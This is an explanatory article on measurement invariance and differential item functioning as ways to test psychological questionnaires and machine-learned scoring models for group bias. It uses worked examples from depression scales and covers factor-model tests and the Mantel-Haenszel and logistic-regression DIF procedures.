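# Measurement invariance and differential item functioning as tests for group bias in predictive models

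## What does it mean to measure the same thing in two groups?

A test, questionnaire or other measuring procedure has measurement invariance when people who are equal in the attribute it measures have the same chance of each possible result, whatever group they belong to. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of measurement invariance in a single question. Both ideas come from psychometrics, the study of how to measure psychological attributes such as intelligence, depression or reading skill. Researchers developed them amid disputes over whether ability tests were fair to black Americans, and some now apply them to machine-learned models that score people.

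Researchers cannot observe depression directly, as they can height. Psychometricians call such an attribute a construct and represent it in their statistical models with an unobserved quantity, the latent variable, usually written θ (theta). Researchers observe responses to items, the individual questions or tasks of a test, and treat each response as a fallible sign of θ.

The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale (CES-D) is a widely used questionnaire with 20 items. Each item is a statement, such as "I felt sad" or "My sleep was restless", and respondents rate how often it applied to them over the past week, from 0 (rarely or none of the time) to 3 (most or all of the time). Total scores range from 0 to 60. Item 17 is "I had crying spells". If a man and a woman are equally depressed, should we expect them to give the same answer to this item?

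Carleton, Thibodeau and colleagues (2013), in *The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale*, compared men's and women's answers in about 4,600 people from five samples, including students, rehabilitation patients and a national survey of US adults. For each item, they plotted the likely response against the total score, called an item characteristic curve, separately for men and women. The two curves were close together on nearly every item but differed on item 17. At low levels of depression, both sexes mostly chose 0, but the most depressed men were most likely to choose 1, while the most depressed women were more likely to choose 2 or 3. The researchers suspected that cultural norms about showing emotion explained the difference. They judged the gap between curves by eye, so their result is better evidence that a difference exists than of its exact size.

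Cole and colleagues (2000) found similar results among 2,340 older residents of New Haven in *Test of item-response bias in the CES-D scale*. When women and men had the same overall depressive symptoms, the women's odds of giving a higher answer on the crying item were 2.14 times the men's (95% confidence interval 1.60 to 2.82). Black respondents also gave higher answers than equally depressed white respondents to "people are unfriendly" and "people dislike me".

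Psychometricians call the group whose possible disadvantage is under study the focal group, and the other the reference group. For the crying item, the focal group is women if the analyst fears that the scale overstates women's depression, or men if the analyst fears that it misses depressed men.

### The formal definition

Write X for the response and G for the group. Measurement invariance is the condition

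P(X | θ, G) = P(X | θ)

The equation means that people at the same level of the construct have the same probability of giving a particular response, whichever group they belong to. If this is true, knowing someone's sex does not help us predict their answer once we know how depressed they are. The equation has to hold for every response, every level of θ and every group. *Different Kinds of DIF* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) traces the idea to Frederic Lord, who in 1980 required an item to have the same characteristic curve in every group, and to William Meredith, who extended it to other statistical models in 1993.

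X can be the full set of responses to a questionnaire, the total score, or the answer to one item. An item has DIF when the condition fails with X as the answer to that item. If the full set of responses is invariant, so are each item and any score computed from the responses. The converse does not hold, because a total score can be unbiased even when its items are biased.

The condition also covers the whole distribution of responses. If equally depressed men and women gave the same answer on average, but the men's answers were more scattered, invariance would still fail.

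DIF can be uniform or nonuniform. Uniform DIF favours one group by the same amount at every level of the construct, while nonuniform DIF changes in size or direction with the level. The crying item in the CES-D study by Carleton and colleagues showed nonuniform DIF because the gap between the sexes opened only as depression rose. They therefore warned against subtracting a fixed amount from every woman's score, which would penalise women with few symptoms and still leave severely depressed women with scores that were too high. Crying items can also show uniform DIF. *State of the psychometric methods* (2019) describes an analysis of 51 depression items in which three showed DIF by gender, two of them about crying, and all three were uniform. Women needed a lower level of depression than men to reach each response category.

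Borsboom and colleagues illustrate the definition with height, which can be measured directly. They imagine psychologists who have no rulers and so assess height by questionnaire. One item is "I would do well on a basketball team." A woman 5.8 feet tall thinks of a women's team and agrees, while a man of the same height thinks of a men's team and disagrees. Their responses differ by group even though θ is equal, so the item has DIF, although both people answered sensibly.

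Depression can't be measured directly, as length can with a ruler. Researchers must either estimate a person's level of depression, θ, with a statistical model or replace it with a matching variable, a score used to match people from different groups before comparing their responses. This is usually the total score on the same questionnaire. Much of the difficulty in testing for invariance comes from using an estimate or a matching variable in place of θ itself, including when analysts use factor models to test increasingly strict levels of invariance.

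### Impact, measurement bias and predictive bias

Two groups' average scores can differ because the groups really differ in the construct, which psychometricians call impact. They can also differ because of measurement bias, where the measure produces a difference between the groups among people with the same θ. A difference in average scores is therefore not by itself evidence of bias. Impact and bias can occur separately or together, and when they occur together they can be in opposite directions.

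This table gives invented figures for a depression scale. To keep the arithmetic easy, we assume that everyone is either mildly or severely depressed.

| Situation | Share severely depressed (men / women) | Expected score if mild (men / women) | Expected score if severe (men / women) | Group average (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact without bias | 20% / 40% | 8 / 8 | 28 / 28 | 12 / 16 |
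| Two biased items cancel | 40% / 40% | 8 / 8 | 28 / 28 | 16 / 16 |
| Bias hides a real difference | 40% / 20% | 8 / 12 | 28 / 32 | 16 / 16 |

In the first row, women average four points more than men, but equally depressed men and women have the same expected score, so the whole gap is impact. In the second row, at each level of depression, a crying item adds one point to women's scores and an irritability item adds one point to men's. Both items have DIF, but the totals match. The last row is the most troubling for anyone who checks fairness by comparing averages, because the averages are equal even though the scale is biased. Men are severely depressed twice as often as women, but the scale gives every woman four points too many.

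In practice, DIF in different items can cancel out in the total score. Borsboom (2006), in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?*, comments on five analyses of the same data from the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of cognitive functioning, given in English and Spanish. All five found DIF in the same four of its 21 items. English speakers had an easier time naming the season, the state and the city. Spanish speakers had an easier time repeating the phrase "no ifs, ands, or buts", which is much less of a tongue-twister in its literal Spanish translation. These and other effects nearly balanced across the test, so the total score was almost unbiased, and deleting the four items could have made it more biased.

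Borsboom also cautions that biases that cancel do so across a population, not in each person's score, which matters whenever a score has consequences for individuals. A researcher comparing the average cognitive functioning of the two language groups can accept biases that cancel, but this doesn't help a patient who is misdiagnosed because they belong to one of those groups.

Impact and DIF can also occur together. *General and specific components of depression and anxiety in an adolescent population* (2011) found that girls were about 0.52 standard deviations above boys on latent depression. When the researchers allowed two items, "I cried a lot" and "I thought I looked ugly", to differ by sex over and above depression itself, that gap shrank only to 0.49, although the extra difference on the crying item was large, at 0.91. The crying item was clearly biased as a sign of depression, but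 this bias explained very little of the difference between girls and boys.

Similar diagnostic accuracy in two groups does not rule out bias in a scale. Han, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Geriatric Depression Scale*, studied 6,525 Koreans aged 60 or over and found that women endorsed "feel like crying" more readily than men with comparable scores, a difference usually classified as large. They then compared the accuracy of their ten-item scale by sex, using the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen depressed person outscores a randomly chosen person without depression. It was 0.856 for men and 0.817 for women, and they treated the scale as working equivalently for both. But the area under the curve depends only on how people rank within their own sex. Adding three points to every woman's score would leave it unchanged, yet would push more women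 than equally depressed men over a shared cutoff.

Predictive bias, by contrast, concerns the relationship between a score and an outside outcome, such as college grades or later job performance. In the classic definition, which the educational researcher T. Anne Cleary gave in the 1960s, one regression line predicts the outcome from the score for everybody. The test is biased against a group if the line's predictions are consistently too low for its members, and biased in the group's favour if they are consistently too high. An analyst checking for predictive bias compares people with the same observed score, whereas one checking for measurement bias compares people with the same θ.

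Because scores contain error, the two comparisons can disagree. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women complete the unbiased scale in the first row of the table, and 10% of mildly depressed people and 30% of severely depressed people score close to 20, regardless of sex. Among the men, 80 with mild and 60 with severe depression get such a score, so 43% of the men who score near 20 are severely depressed. Among the women, the counts are 60 and 120, so 67% of those who score near 20 are severely depressed. If severe depression leads to more sick leave, women with a score of 20 will take more of it than men with the same score, and a common regression line will underpredict for women. The questionnaire then shows predictive bias in Cleary's sense even though it has no measurement bias. A biased questionnaire can also produce matching regression lines if its bias offsets the difference in how common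 severe depression is.

Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, worked out when checks on observed scores can reveal measurement bias. They concluded that the conditions are restrictive, and that studies that use only observed measures generally cannot show whether measurement bias is present.

### From fair selection to fair items

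Cleary was writing soon after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers and by universities that received federal money. Tests for jobs and college places immediately came under scrutiny. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) recounts that Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported institutions and found little evidence that the test mispredicted black students' grades. Later, larger studies found that it overpredicted them. Meanwhile, public opposition grew. The Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized tests in 1969, and in 1974 the NAACP called for a similar moratorium on tests that had not been corrected for cultural bias.

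Researchers in the early 1970s proposed rival definitions of fair selection. Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness depends on how a test is used rather than on the test itself, and proposed that the number of candidates selected from each group should be proportional to the number who would succeed. Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that candidates who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group. Richard Darlington had already shown that several such criteria contradict one another except in special cases, such as when a test predicts perfectly. Machine-learning researchers later arrived at some of the same criteria under names such as separation and sufficiency.

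By the late 1970s, work on selection had largely stopped without agreement on which definition to use, but research on individual items continued. In 1968, Cleary and Thomas Hilton had looked for items that worked differently by race and social class. In 1979, Janice Scheuneman set out the condition now associated with DIF, which is that people of the same ability should have the same probability of a correct answer, whatever their group. DIF studies were attractive partly because they need only the test responses and the test-takers' group membership, while a study of predictive bias also needs an outcome such as grades, which may come years later and may itself be biased. However, because a DIF study uses the test as its own standard of comparison, it can miss a distortion that runs through all the items.

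Professional guidance came to treat fairness more broadly. The American Psychological Association prepares the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* jointly with two other organisations, the National Council on Measurement in Education and the American Educational Research Association. The three organisations' *history of the standards* lists editions from 1966, 1974, 1985, 1999 and 2014. The 2014 edition merged three earlier chapters into one on fairness, which, according to the Buros summary of the *2014 Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, presents fairness as a fundamental part of validity at every stage from design to use. The Standards define fairness as responsiveness to individual characteristics and testing contexts, so that scores support valid interpretations for their intended uses. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 14* (2026) lists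 the views of fairness that the Standards combine: equitable treatment during testing, absence of measurement bias, access to the construct being measured, and valid interpretation of each individual's score. Invariance bears most directly on measurement bias. A test could satisfy the equation above and still treat people unfairly, for instance if some never had a chance to learn the material.

### Models that score people

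Software that scores essays or screens job applicants often relies on a trained model, which turns inputs such as text, speech or video into a score for a person. Developers train the model on examples that pair a person's features (input variables such as how often someone uses the word "I" or how long they pause before answering) with a label, the score that the model should reproduce. For a depression model, the label might be a CES-D total or a clinician's rating. Developers often call labels ground truth, although they contain error like any other measurement. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the labels. The model can then score people who never filled in a questionnaire.

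Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that a predictive model closely resembles a test. Features correspond to items, feature values correspond to responses, and adding up the answers to score a questionnaire is a simple linear model. Yet in 2019 they knew of no counterpart to differential item functioning in machine learning, though researchers have since begun to develop one.

The same formal question applies to a predictive model if X is the model's prediction and θ is still the person's actual level of depression. If equally depressed men and women receive systematically different predictions, the model has machine-learning measurement bias. High accuracy does not rule this out. A model trained on CES-D totals learns to predict a score that depends partly on the crying item, and checking its predictions against other CES-D totals won't reveal the distortion because those totals contain it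 too. The model's features can also add distortion that wasn't in the questionnaire. If depressed women talk about sadness more openly than equally depressed men, a model that relies on counts of sad words will tend to give the women higher scores, even if every label is correct.

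## How is measurement invariance tested with factor models?

Psychometricians usually test a questionnaire for measurement invariance by fitting a factor model, which splits each answer into a part that depends on the latent variable and a part that does not. They fit the same model to two or more groups at once, then check how much worse it fits when they force the groups to share its parameters. For a single item, the model is

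x = τ_g + λ_g θ + ε

where x is a person's answer, θ is their level of the construct, and the subscript g marks the numbers that can differ between groups. The intercept, τ, is the expected answer of a person whose θ is zero. The loading, λ, is the rise in the expected answer when θ rises by one unit, so an item with a high loading responds strongly to the construct. The residual, ε, is the difference between a person's actual answer and their expected one. Residuals average zero, but their variance can also differ between groups.

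If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, the intercepts, loadings and residual variances determine how likely each set of answers is at each θ. If all three are equal across groups for every item, the formal definition of measurement invariance is therefore satisfied. The groups can still differ in the average and spread of θ, because these differences are impact rather than bias.

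θ has no natural zero or unit, so analysts have to choose them. Cole and Lacey (2023), in *Algorithms for Measurement Invariance Testing*, describe a common solution. The analyst gives θ a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference group, estimates both freely in the focal group, and assumes that at least one anchor item works identically in both. The answers alone cannot prove that assumption. Suppose that every item has a loading of 0.8 and that every intercept is 0.4 higher for women than for men. The model would fit exactly as well if the intercepts were equal and women's average θ were 0.5 higher, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

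### The four levels

Analysts usually test invariance in steps, each adding a constraint to those before it. The table's last column lists the comparisons that each level of invariance conventionally permits, although some researchers dispute that these comparisons require invariance.

| Level | What the analyst holds equal | What a failure looks like | What the analyst can then compare |
|---|---|---|---|
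| Configural | The number of factors and which items belong to each | Items form three clusters in one group and two in the other | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | An item follows the construct more closely in one group | How θ varies and how it relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | People with the same θ have different expected answers | Average θ |
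| Strict | Also the residual variances | Answers scatter more widely in one group | The full spread of answers at a given θ |

Configural invariance comes first because, without it, the groups have no common latent variable to compare.

Cole and Lacey give an example of how metric invariance can fail. A researcher measures parents' responsiveness to their children using items that include how often they drive the child to school. In the suburbs, more responsive parents might drive more often. In a city, very responsive parents may walk with their children or take the bus, so the item has a smaller loading there. A one-point difference in answers then corresponds to different amounts of responsiveness in the two places, so the researcher can't fairly compare how strongly responsiveness relates to, say, children's behaviour.

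Scalar invariance fails, for example, if a depression scale has five items with loadings of 0.8 for both men and women, and four have the same intercept for both sexes, but the fifth has an intercept of 1.0 for men and 1.4 for women. A man with a θ of 1 has an expected answer of 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 on the fifth item, while an equally depressed woman has an expected answer of 2.2. The gap is 0.4 at every level of depression, so this is uniform DIF. Averaged over the five items, the gap is 0.08. Since a one-unit rise in θ raises the scale average by 0.8, the bias makes women look 0.1 units more depressed than they are, or 0.1 standard deviations if θ has a standard deviation of 1.

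Unequal loadings produce nonuniform DIF instead. If the fifth item had an intercept of 1.0 for everyone but a loading of 0.5 for men and 0.8 for women, equally depressed men and women would have the same expected answer when θ is 0. The women's expected answer would be 0.3 higher when θ is 1 and 0.6 higher when θ is 2. This resembles the crying item on the CES-D, where men's and women's answers diverged as depression rose.

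Even when intercepts and loadings match, unequal residual variances can cause people with the same θ to pass a cutoff at different rates in different groups. For example, if men and women with a θ of 1 both have an expected answer of 1.8, but the residual standard deviation is 0.5 for men and 1.0 for women, about 2% of these men and 16% of these women would score above 2.8. Strict invariance rarely holds in practice, and many analysts stop at the scalar level, which guarantees only that people with the same θ have the same expected answer.

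### Why ordinal answers need thresholds

Each CES-D item has only four possible answers, scored 0 to 3. A straight line suits such answers poorly because it can predict impossible values such as 3.6 and makes the step from 0 to 1 equal to the step from 2 to 3. Analysts therefore often assume that an unobserved, continuous response underlies each answer. The respondent chooses a higher category each time this response crosses a cut point, or threshold. An item with four answers has three thresholds, which replace the single intercept.

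Thresholds allow DIF to affect one answer and not the others. Suppose that, for severely depressed people of either sex, the underlying response to a crying item averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1. If women choose the top answer when that response exceeds 2.0, and men only when it exceeds 2.5, about 16% of these women but only 7% of these men will choose it. The lower thresholds could still be the same for both sexes. Cole and Lacey imagine a similar case in which parents report how often they help their child get dressed. Parents of children under three are especially likely to answer "always", however responsive they are, because few children that young can dress themselves.

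A factor model with thresholds can take the same form as the models of item response theory, the branch of psychometrics where most DIF research began.

### How much worse is too much worse?

Adding constraints to a model can never improve its fit to the data, so analysts need a way to decide whether a loss of fit is large enough to count against invariance. The traditional method is the chi-square difference test, also called the likelihood ratio test. The analyst doubles the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, which measure how probable the observed answers are under each model. If the constraints are true, the result should follow a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of parameters the constraints removed.

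Cole and Lacey ran these tests on answers from 4,359 Australian parents, most of whom had a child under one. Six items measured parental warmth, including "How often do you hug or hold this child for no particular reason?" When they compared mothers with fathers, forcing the loadings to be equal lowered the log-likelihood from −21,292.6 to −21,297.6. Doubling the difference gives about 10.2, and dividing by a correction for the distribution of the answers gives 8.5. With five degrees of freedom, chance would produce a value at least this large 13% of the time, so equal loadings were plausible. Forcing the thresholds to be equal as well gave a value of 83.6 with 12 degrees of freedom, which chance would almost never produce, so scalar invariance failed. It held easily when they compared parents of boys with parents of girls.

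Even the first of those results depended on how Cole and Lacey set up the model. In a version where an item's thresholds could move only together, requiring equal loadings made the fit significantly worse. They rejected metric invariance between mothers and fathers, but described the rejection as equivocal.

The chi-square test also depends heavily on sample size. With thousands of respondents, a trivial difference between groups can be statistically significant, and with few respondents the test can miss a serious one. In 2002, Gordon Cheung and Roger Rensvold proposed that researchers look instead at changes in fit indices, two of which are now standard:

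- The comparative fit index (CFI) shows how much better a model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. Its maximum is 1.
- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit while allowing for the model's complexity. A value of 0 is best.

The most common cut-offs come from simulations, in which researchers create artificial data with a known violation and record how much each fit index changes. *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (2007) describes two such studies of violations in loadings, intercepts and residual variances. Researchers who follow it usually accept the stricter model if CFI falls by no more than .010 and RMSEA rises by no more than .015. Many also check the standardized root mean square residual (SRMR), which summarises the gaps between the observed correlations and those the model predicts. They allow it to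 rise by up to .030 when testing loadings and up to .010 when testing intercepts.

Other simulations support different cut-offs. *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* (Meade, Johnson and Braddy, 2008) found that fit indices were much less sensitive to sample size than chi-square tests, but suggested a CFI cut-off of .002 instead of the usual .01. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* reviews evidence that the usual cut-offs do not generalise well, and proposes that researchers derive cut-offs suited to their own model and data. The older values are still used, for example in *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* (2025), which acknowledges that there is no consensus on the best indices or values.

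The indices can also disagree, and researchers handle this differently. In *Measurement invariance of the inventory of Callous‑Unemotional traits in different age groups* (2024), constraining loadings to be equal raised RMSEA by only .005 but lowered CFI by .022, and the researchers cautiously concluded that only configural invariance held. *The Italian language postpartum specific anxiety scale* (2023) reported a similar CFI drop of .02 but accepted metric invariance because two other indices had passed. *Structural validation of a brief, multidimensional measure of psychological flexibility and inflexibility* (2026) required at least two of three criteria to be met.

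Such choices may affect published results. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, reviewed how psychologists test invariance and found that studies reporting fit indices tended to achieve higher levels of invariance. Sample size, number of groups and model size were generally unrelated to the level achieved.

### Results for three questionnaires

Carreno, Eisenbeck and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Cultural Psychometric Analysis of the Mature Happiness Scale-Revised*, tested a seven-item measure of inner harmony on 2,130 people in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom, Spain and Hungary. Respondents rated statements such as "I am at peace with myself" from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the answers as continuous. They obtained these CFI values:

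| Groups | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries | .969 | .962 | .941 |
| Men and women | .971 | .969 | .956 |
| Three age groups | .968 | .968 | .962 |
| People with and without a mental disorder diagnosis | .967 | .965 | .960 |

When the researchers held the loadings equal across countries, CFI fell by .007, within the usual limit of .010. When they also held the intercepts equal, it fell by another .021, well over the limit. Researchers can therefore compare how mature happiness relates to other variables in the five countries, but not its average level. The average total was 22.7 in the United Kingdom and 24.6 in Spain, on a scale from 7 to 35. British respondents may have been less happy, or they may have chosen lower answers than equally happy Spaniards. CFI hardly changed across age groups, so the finding that older people had somewhat higher scores is better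 supported.

Scalar invariance also failed between men and women. Carreno and colleagues acknowledged both failures in their results, but wrote in the abstract that they had found invariance across countries and gender. They also reported that men scored higher than women, with medians of 25 and 24. Unequal intercepts could have contributed to this small difference.

The same data would support different conclusions under other criteria. RMSEA never rose by more than .008, so every comparison would pass on that index alone. Scalar invariance would fail for all four groupings under the CFI cut-off of .002 that Meade and colleagues suggested. The chi-square test would reject even equal loadings across countries.

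Randriamady, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural adaptation and psychometric properties of the 8-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8)*, obtained a more favourable result for a depression questionnaire in southwestern Madagascar. They interviewed local people about how they described distress, adapted the wording of the eight items, and gave the questionnaire to 809 people aged 16 and over. Respondents reported on how many of the past 14 days they had experienced each symptom, and the researchers sorted the answers into four ordered categories. They therefore used a model with thresholds, and held the thresholds equal before the loadings. When they compared groups by sex, ethnicity, education and age, CFI never changed by more than .007 and RMSEA never rose, so invariance held at every level they tested.

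The interviews support this result, because people from different ethnic groups described depressive symptoms in similar ways. But some groups were small, including 123 Antandroy people and 118 people of other or mixed ethnicity, and a test with so few respondents can easily miss DIF. When the researchers compared education levels, even the least constrained model had an RMSEA of .085, slightly above their limit of .08 for good fit. They also concluded that differences in average scores were unbiased, but they report no test of whether the underlying responses had equal intercepts, which can still differ in this procedure after the thresholds and loadings match. Finally, the researchers added crying to their fieldwork questionnaire after local people named it as a symptom. But this analysis covered only the original eight items, so it did not test the kind of item that caused problems in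 the CES-D.

A much larger study shows that a questionnaire can be invariant across some groupings but not others. *Measurement invariance of the SF-12 among different demographic groups* (Galenkamp, Stronks and colleagues, 2018) examined a 12-item health questionnaire in 23,146 residents of Amsterdam. Among 4,615 people of Dutch origin, all four levels of invariance held across gender, age and education groups. Across six ethnic groups, invariance failed from the metric level onward. Adjusting for DIF reduced the ethnic differences in physical health and, to a lesser extent, in mental health. Bias in the questionnaire had therefore exaggerated the differences but did not fully explain them.

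### What analysts do after a failure

*The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) reports that psychologists rarely test for invariance and that violations are frequent. Analysts who find a violation can still compare groups if they can model it.

The simplest approach is partial invariance, in which the analyst lets the parameters that differ vary between groups and holds the others equal. In the five-item example above, this means giving men and women separate intercepts on the fifth item. The other four items then determine the difference in average θ, so the gap of 0.4 no longer distorts it. This corrects the comparison within the factor model, but raw scores calculated by adding up the answers still include the extra 0.4 for women.

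Putnick and Bornstein found partial invariance in about a third of the tests they reviewed. Simulations that Cole and Lacey summarise suggest that estimates of group differences are generally unbiased when the model includes the DIF actually present, but the analyst has to find that DIF first. Software can estimate how much releasing each constraint would improve the model's fit, but some of the largest improvements will be due to chance in the sample. Researchers also disagree about how many items can differ before a comparison becomes meaningless. In 1989, Barbara Byrne and colleagues made the influential argument that some comparisons remain possible as long as only a minority of items have unequal loadings.

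*Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) relies on partial invariance to compare Black and white Americans in four surveys from 2008 and 2016. Loadings were generally equal, but thresholds were not. The paper argues that four anchor items with equal loadings are enough for an unbiased comparison of averages, even if their thresholds differ. Cole and Lacey, however, require anchors to have equal thresholds too. Their requirement seems right, because equal loadings give the two groups the same unit of θ but not the same zero point. Without a common zero, analysts cannot separate a difference in authoritarian beliefs from a difference in how readily people agree with the items.

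Partial invariance becomes laborious with many groups, since each group may need its own exceptions. Alignment avoids this by searching for the solution with the fewest important differences. Researchers have also applied it to the labels used to train models. It works in two stages:

1. The analyst fits a configural model, with separate loadings and intercepts for each group, and temporarily sets the mean of θ to 0 and its variance to 1 in every group.
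2. An algorithm then adjusts the groups' means and variances, and recalculates the loadings and intercepts so that the fit stays exactly the same. It chooses the values that leave a few large differences between groups and make the rest as small as possible.

Suppose women's true average θ is 0.5 higher than men's, and their true intercept on the fifth item is 0.4 higher. Men have an intercept of 1.0 on all five items. Because the first stage treats the two averages as equal, it estimates women's intercepts as 1.4 on four items and 1.8 on the fifth. If the algorithm raises women's average θ to 0.5, each of their intercepts falls by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Four items then match, and the fifth differs by 0.4.

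Researchers have used alignment with as many as 60 groups. It depends on most items being nearly invariant, and its developers suggested using it when at least about three-quarters are. If most items favoured the same group, the algorithm would tend to treat their shared bias as a real difference in θ.

Both approaches require the analyst to divide people into groups, which is awkward for a variable such as age. A MIMIC model (short for "multiple indicators, multiple causes") instead adds background variables directly to the equations. With one background variable z, it is

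θ = γz + ζ

x = τ + λθ + βz + ε

where ζ is the part of θ that z does not explain. The coefficient γ represents impact, and β represents uniform DIF, because it changes the expected answer among people with the same θ. If z is 1 for women and 0 for men, the fifth item in the example has a β of 0.4. The variable can equally be age in years, and the analyst can add several variables at once. However, the standard MIMIC model assumes equal loadings, so it cannot detect nonuniform DIF.

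Moderated nonlinear factor analysis removes that restriction by letting the loading, the intercept, and the mean and variance of θ all depend on background variables. The loading might be λ = λ₀ + λ₁z, for example. Cole and Lacey used it to study the effects of parent gender, child sex and child age on their warmth scale at the same time. Comparing separate groups would have required 16 groups, even with age reduced to four bands.

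The results showed both impact and DIF. Fathers were less warm than mothers overall and varied more. But the first item, about hugging, kissing and holding the child, exaggerated the difference, because fathers' odds of choosing a higher answer were only about 38% of those of equally warm mothers. The item about having "warm, close times together" became a weaker sign of warmth as children got older.

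Some of these effects have no obvious meaning. When Cole and Lacey divided the children into four age bands, the thresholds differed between bands but followed no steady trend. Cole and Lacey advise analysts to adjust for such effects when estimating people's scores, but not to invent explanations for them.

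## How is differential item functioning detected?

Analysts looking for DIF tend to test one item at a time, whereas factor models usually test a whole questionnaire at once. Most of the DIF procedures come from educational testing, where answers are right or wrong. They work equally well for a yes-or-no question about depression, with "yes" treated as the correct answer.

### Shifted and crossing curves

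An item characteristic curve plots the probability of a correct answer against θ. In item response theory the curve is usually S-shaped, and one common formula for it is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty, b, is the level of θ at which a person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the curve rises at that point. Models for multiple-choice tests often add a guessing parameter, c, which keeps the curve above zero even for people of very low ability.

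Without DIF, a single curve describes both groups. This table gives invented chances of a correct answer for a reference group and two possible focal groups. One focal group's curve is shifted from the reference group's, and the other's crosses it.

| θ | Reference group (a = 1, b = 0) | Focal group, shifted curve (a = 1, b = 0.5) | Focal group, crossing curve (a = 0.5, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
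| −2 | 12% | 8% | 27% |
| −1 | 27% | 18% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 82% | 73% |

The shifted curve shows uniform DIF because the item is harder for the focal group at every level of θ. The gap in the probability of a correct answer is 4 percentage points when θ is −2 and 12 when θ is 0, but the odds ratio is constant. At every level, the reference group's odds of a correct answer (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) are 1.65 times the focal group's.

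The crossing curve shows nonuniform DIF. Weak members of the focal group do better than equally weak members of the reference group, while strong members do worse. Nonuniform DIF can also occur without the curves crossing among the people who take the test. On the CES-D's crying item, for example, the gap between men and women only widened.

### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published their method in 1959 for use in studies of disease, and Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer adapted it to test items in the 1980s. The analyst sorts people by a matching variable, usually the total score, and counts correct and incorrect answers in each group at each score level. The common odds ratio, α, combines the levels:

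α = Σ(A_k × D_k / N_k) / Σ(B_k × C_k / N_k)

At score level k, A and B are the numbers of people in the reference group who answer correctly and incorrectly, C and D are the same numbers for the focal group, and N is the total of all four. Suppose there are three score levels, each with 100 people from each group.

| Total score | Reference, correct (A) | Reference, incorrect (B) | Focal, correct (C) | Focal, incorrect (D) | A × D / N | B × C / N |
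|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 70 | 20 | 80 | 12 | 7 |
| Middle | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 15 | 10 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 70 | 30 | 12 | 7 |
| Sum | | | | | 39 | 24 |

The common odds ratio is 39/24 = 1.625, so among people with the same total score, the reference group has about 1.6 times the focal group's odds of answering correctly.

A chi-square test shows whether chance could explain this. If group made no difference, about 155 of the 300 people in the reference group would be expected to answer correctly, but 170 did. The chi-square is about 6.7, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With a fifth as many people and the same percentages, the chi-square would be about 1, which is not significant.

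The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American company that develops exams, multiplies the natural logarithm of α by −2.35 to put the result on its scale of item difficulty. Here that gives about −1.14, and the minus sign means that the item is harder for the focal group. Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, describes how ETS sorts items into three classes:

- **A:** the value is smaller than 1.0, ignoring its sign, or does not differ significantly from zero.
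- **B:** the item belongs in neither A nor C.
- **C:** the value is at least 1.5, ignoring its sign, and significantly greater than 1.0.

The item in the example falls into class B. A value of 1.0 on this scale corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.53, and 1.5 to about 1.89.

ETS test developers choose class A questions first and turn to class B when they run short. They may use a class C question only if the test's specifications require it. They must document the reason, have another reviewer confirm that the question is necessary, and explain why performance on it is not unfairly related to group membership. When ETS can calculate DIF only after people have taken the test, reviewers who did not work on the test examine every class C question before ETS reports the scores, and ETS drops from the scoring any that they judge possibly unfair. Past results show that questions about military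 matters tend to be harder for women than for men with the same score, so ETS does not write them for tests of general skills.

A test at the 5% level will falsely flag about 5% of items without DIF. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* (2020) reports simulations in which the Mantel-Haenszel procedure raised false flags about as often as statistical theory predicts. If an analyst flags only about 5% of the items in an exam, many of those flags may be due to chance. Stricter thresholds would reduce false alarms, but analysts would miss more items that really have DIF.

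The Mantel-Haenszel procedure can also miss severe nonuniform DIF. Suppose each group has 100 people at each of three score levels, and 20, 50 and 80 answer correctly in the reference group, compared with 30, 50 and 70 in the focal group. The focal group does better at the lowest level and worse at the highest. Both sums in the formula for the common odds ratio are 31.5, so the ratio is exactly 1, which indicates no DIF. Penfield (2003), in *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity*, addressed this by adding a test of whether the odds ratio rises or falls with the score. In simulations, a rule that combined the two tests detected DIF well and kept false alarms under control.

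### Logistic regression

Logistic regression handles both kinds of DIF in one equation:

logit P = β0 + β1θ + β2G + β3θG

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. Analysts usually use the total score in place of θ. The coefficient β1 is how quickly the chance of a correct answer rises with the score, β2 is the gap between the groups when the score is zero, and β3 is the change in that gap for each extra point.

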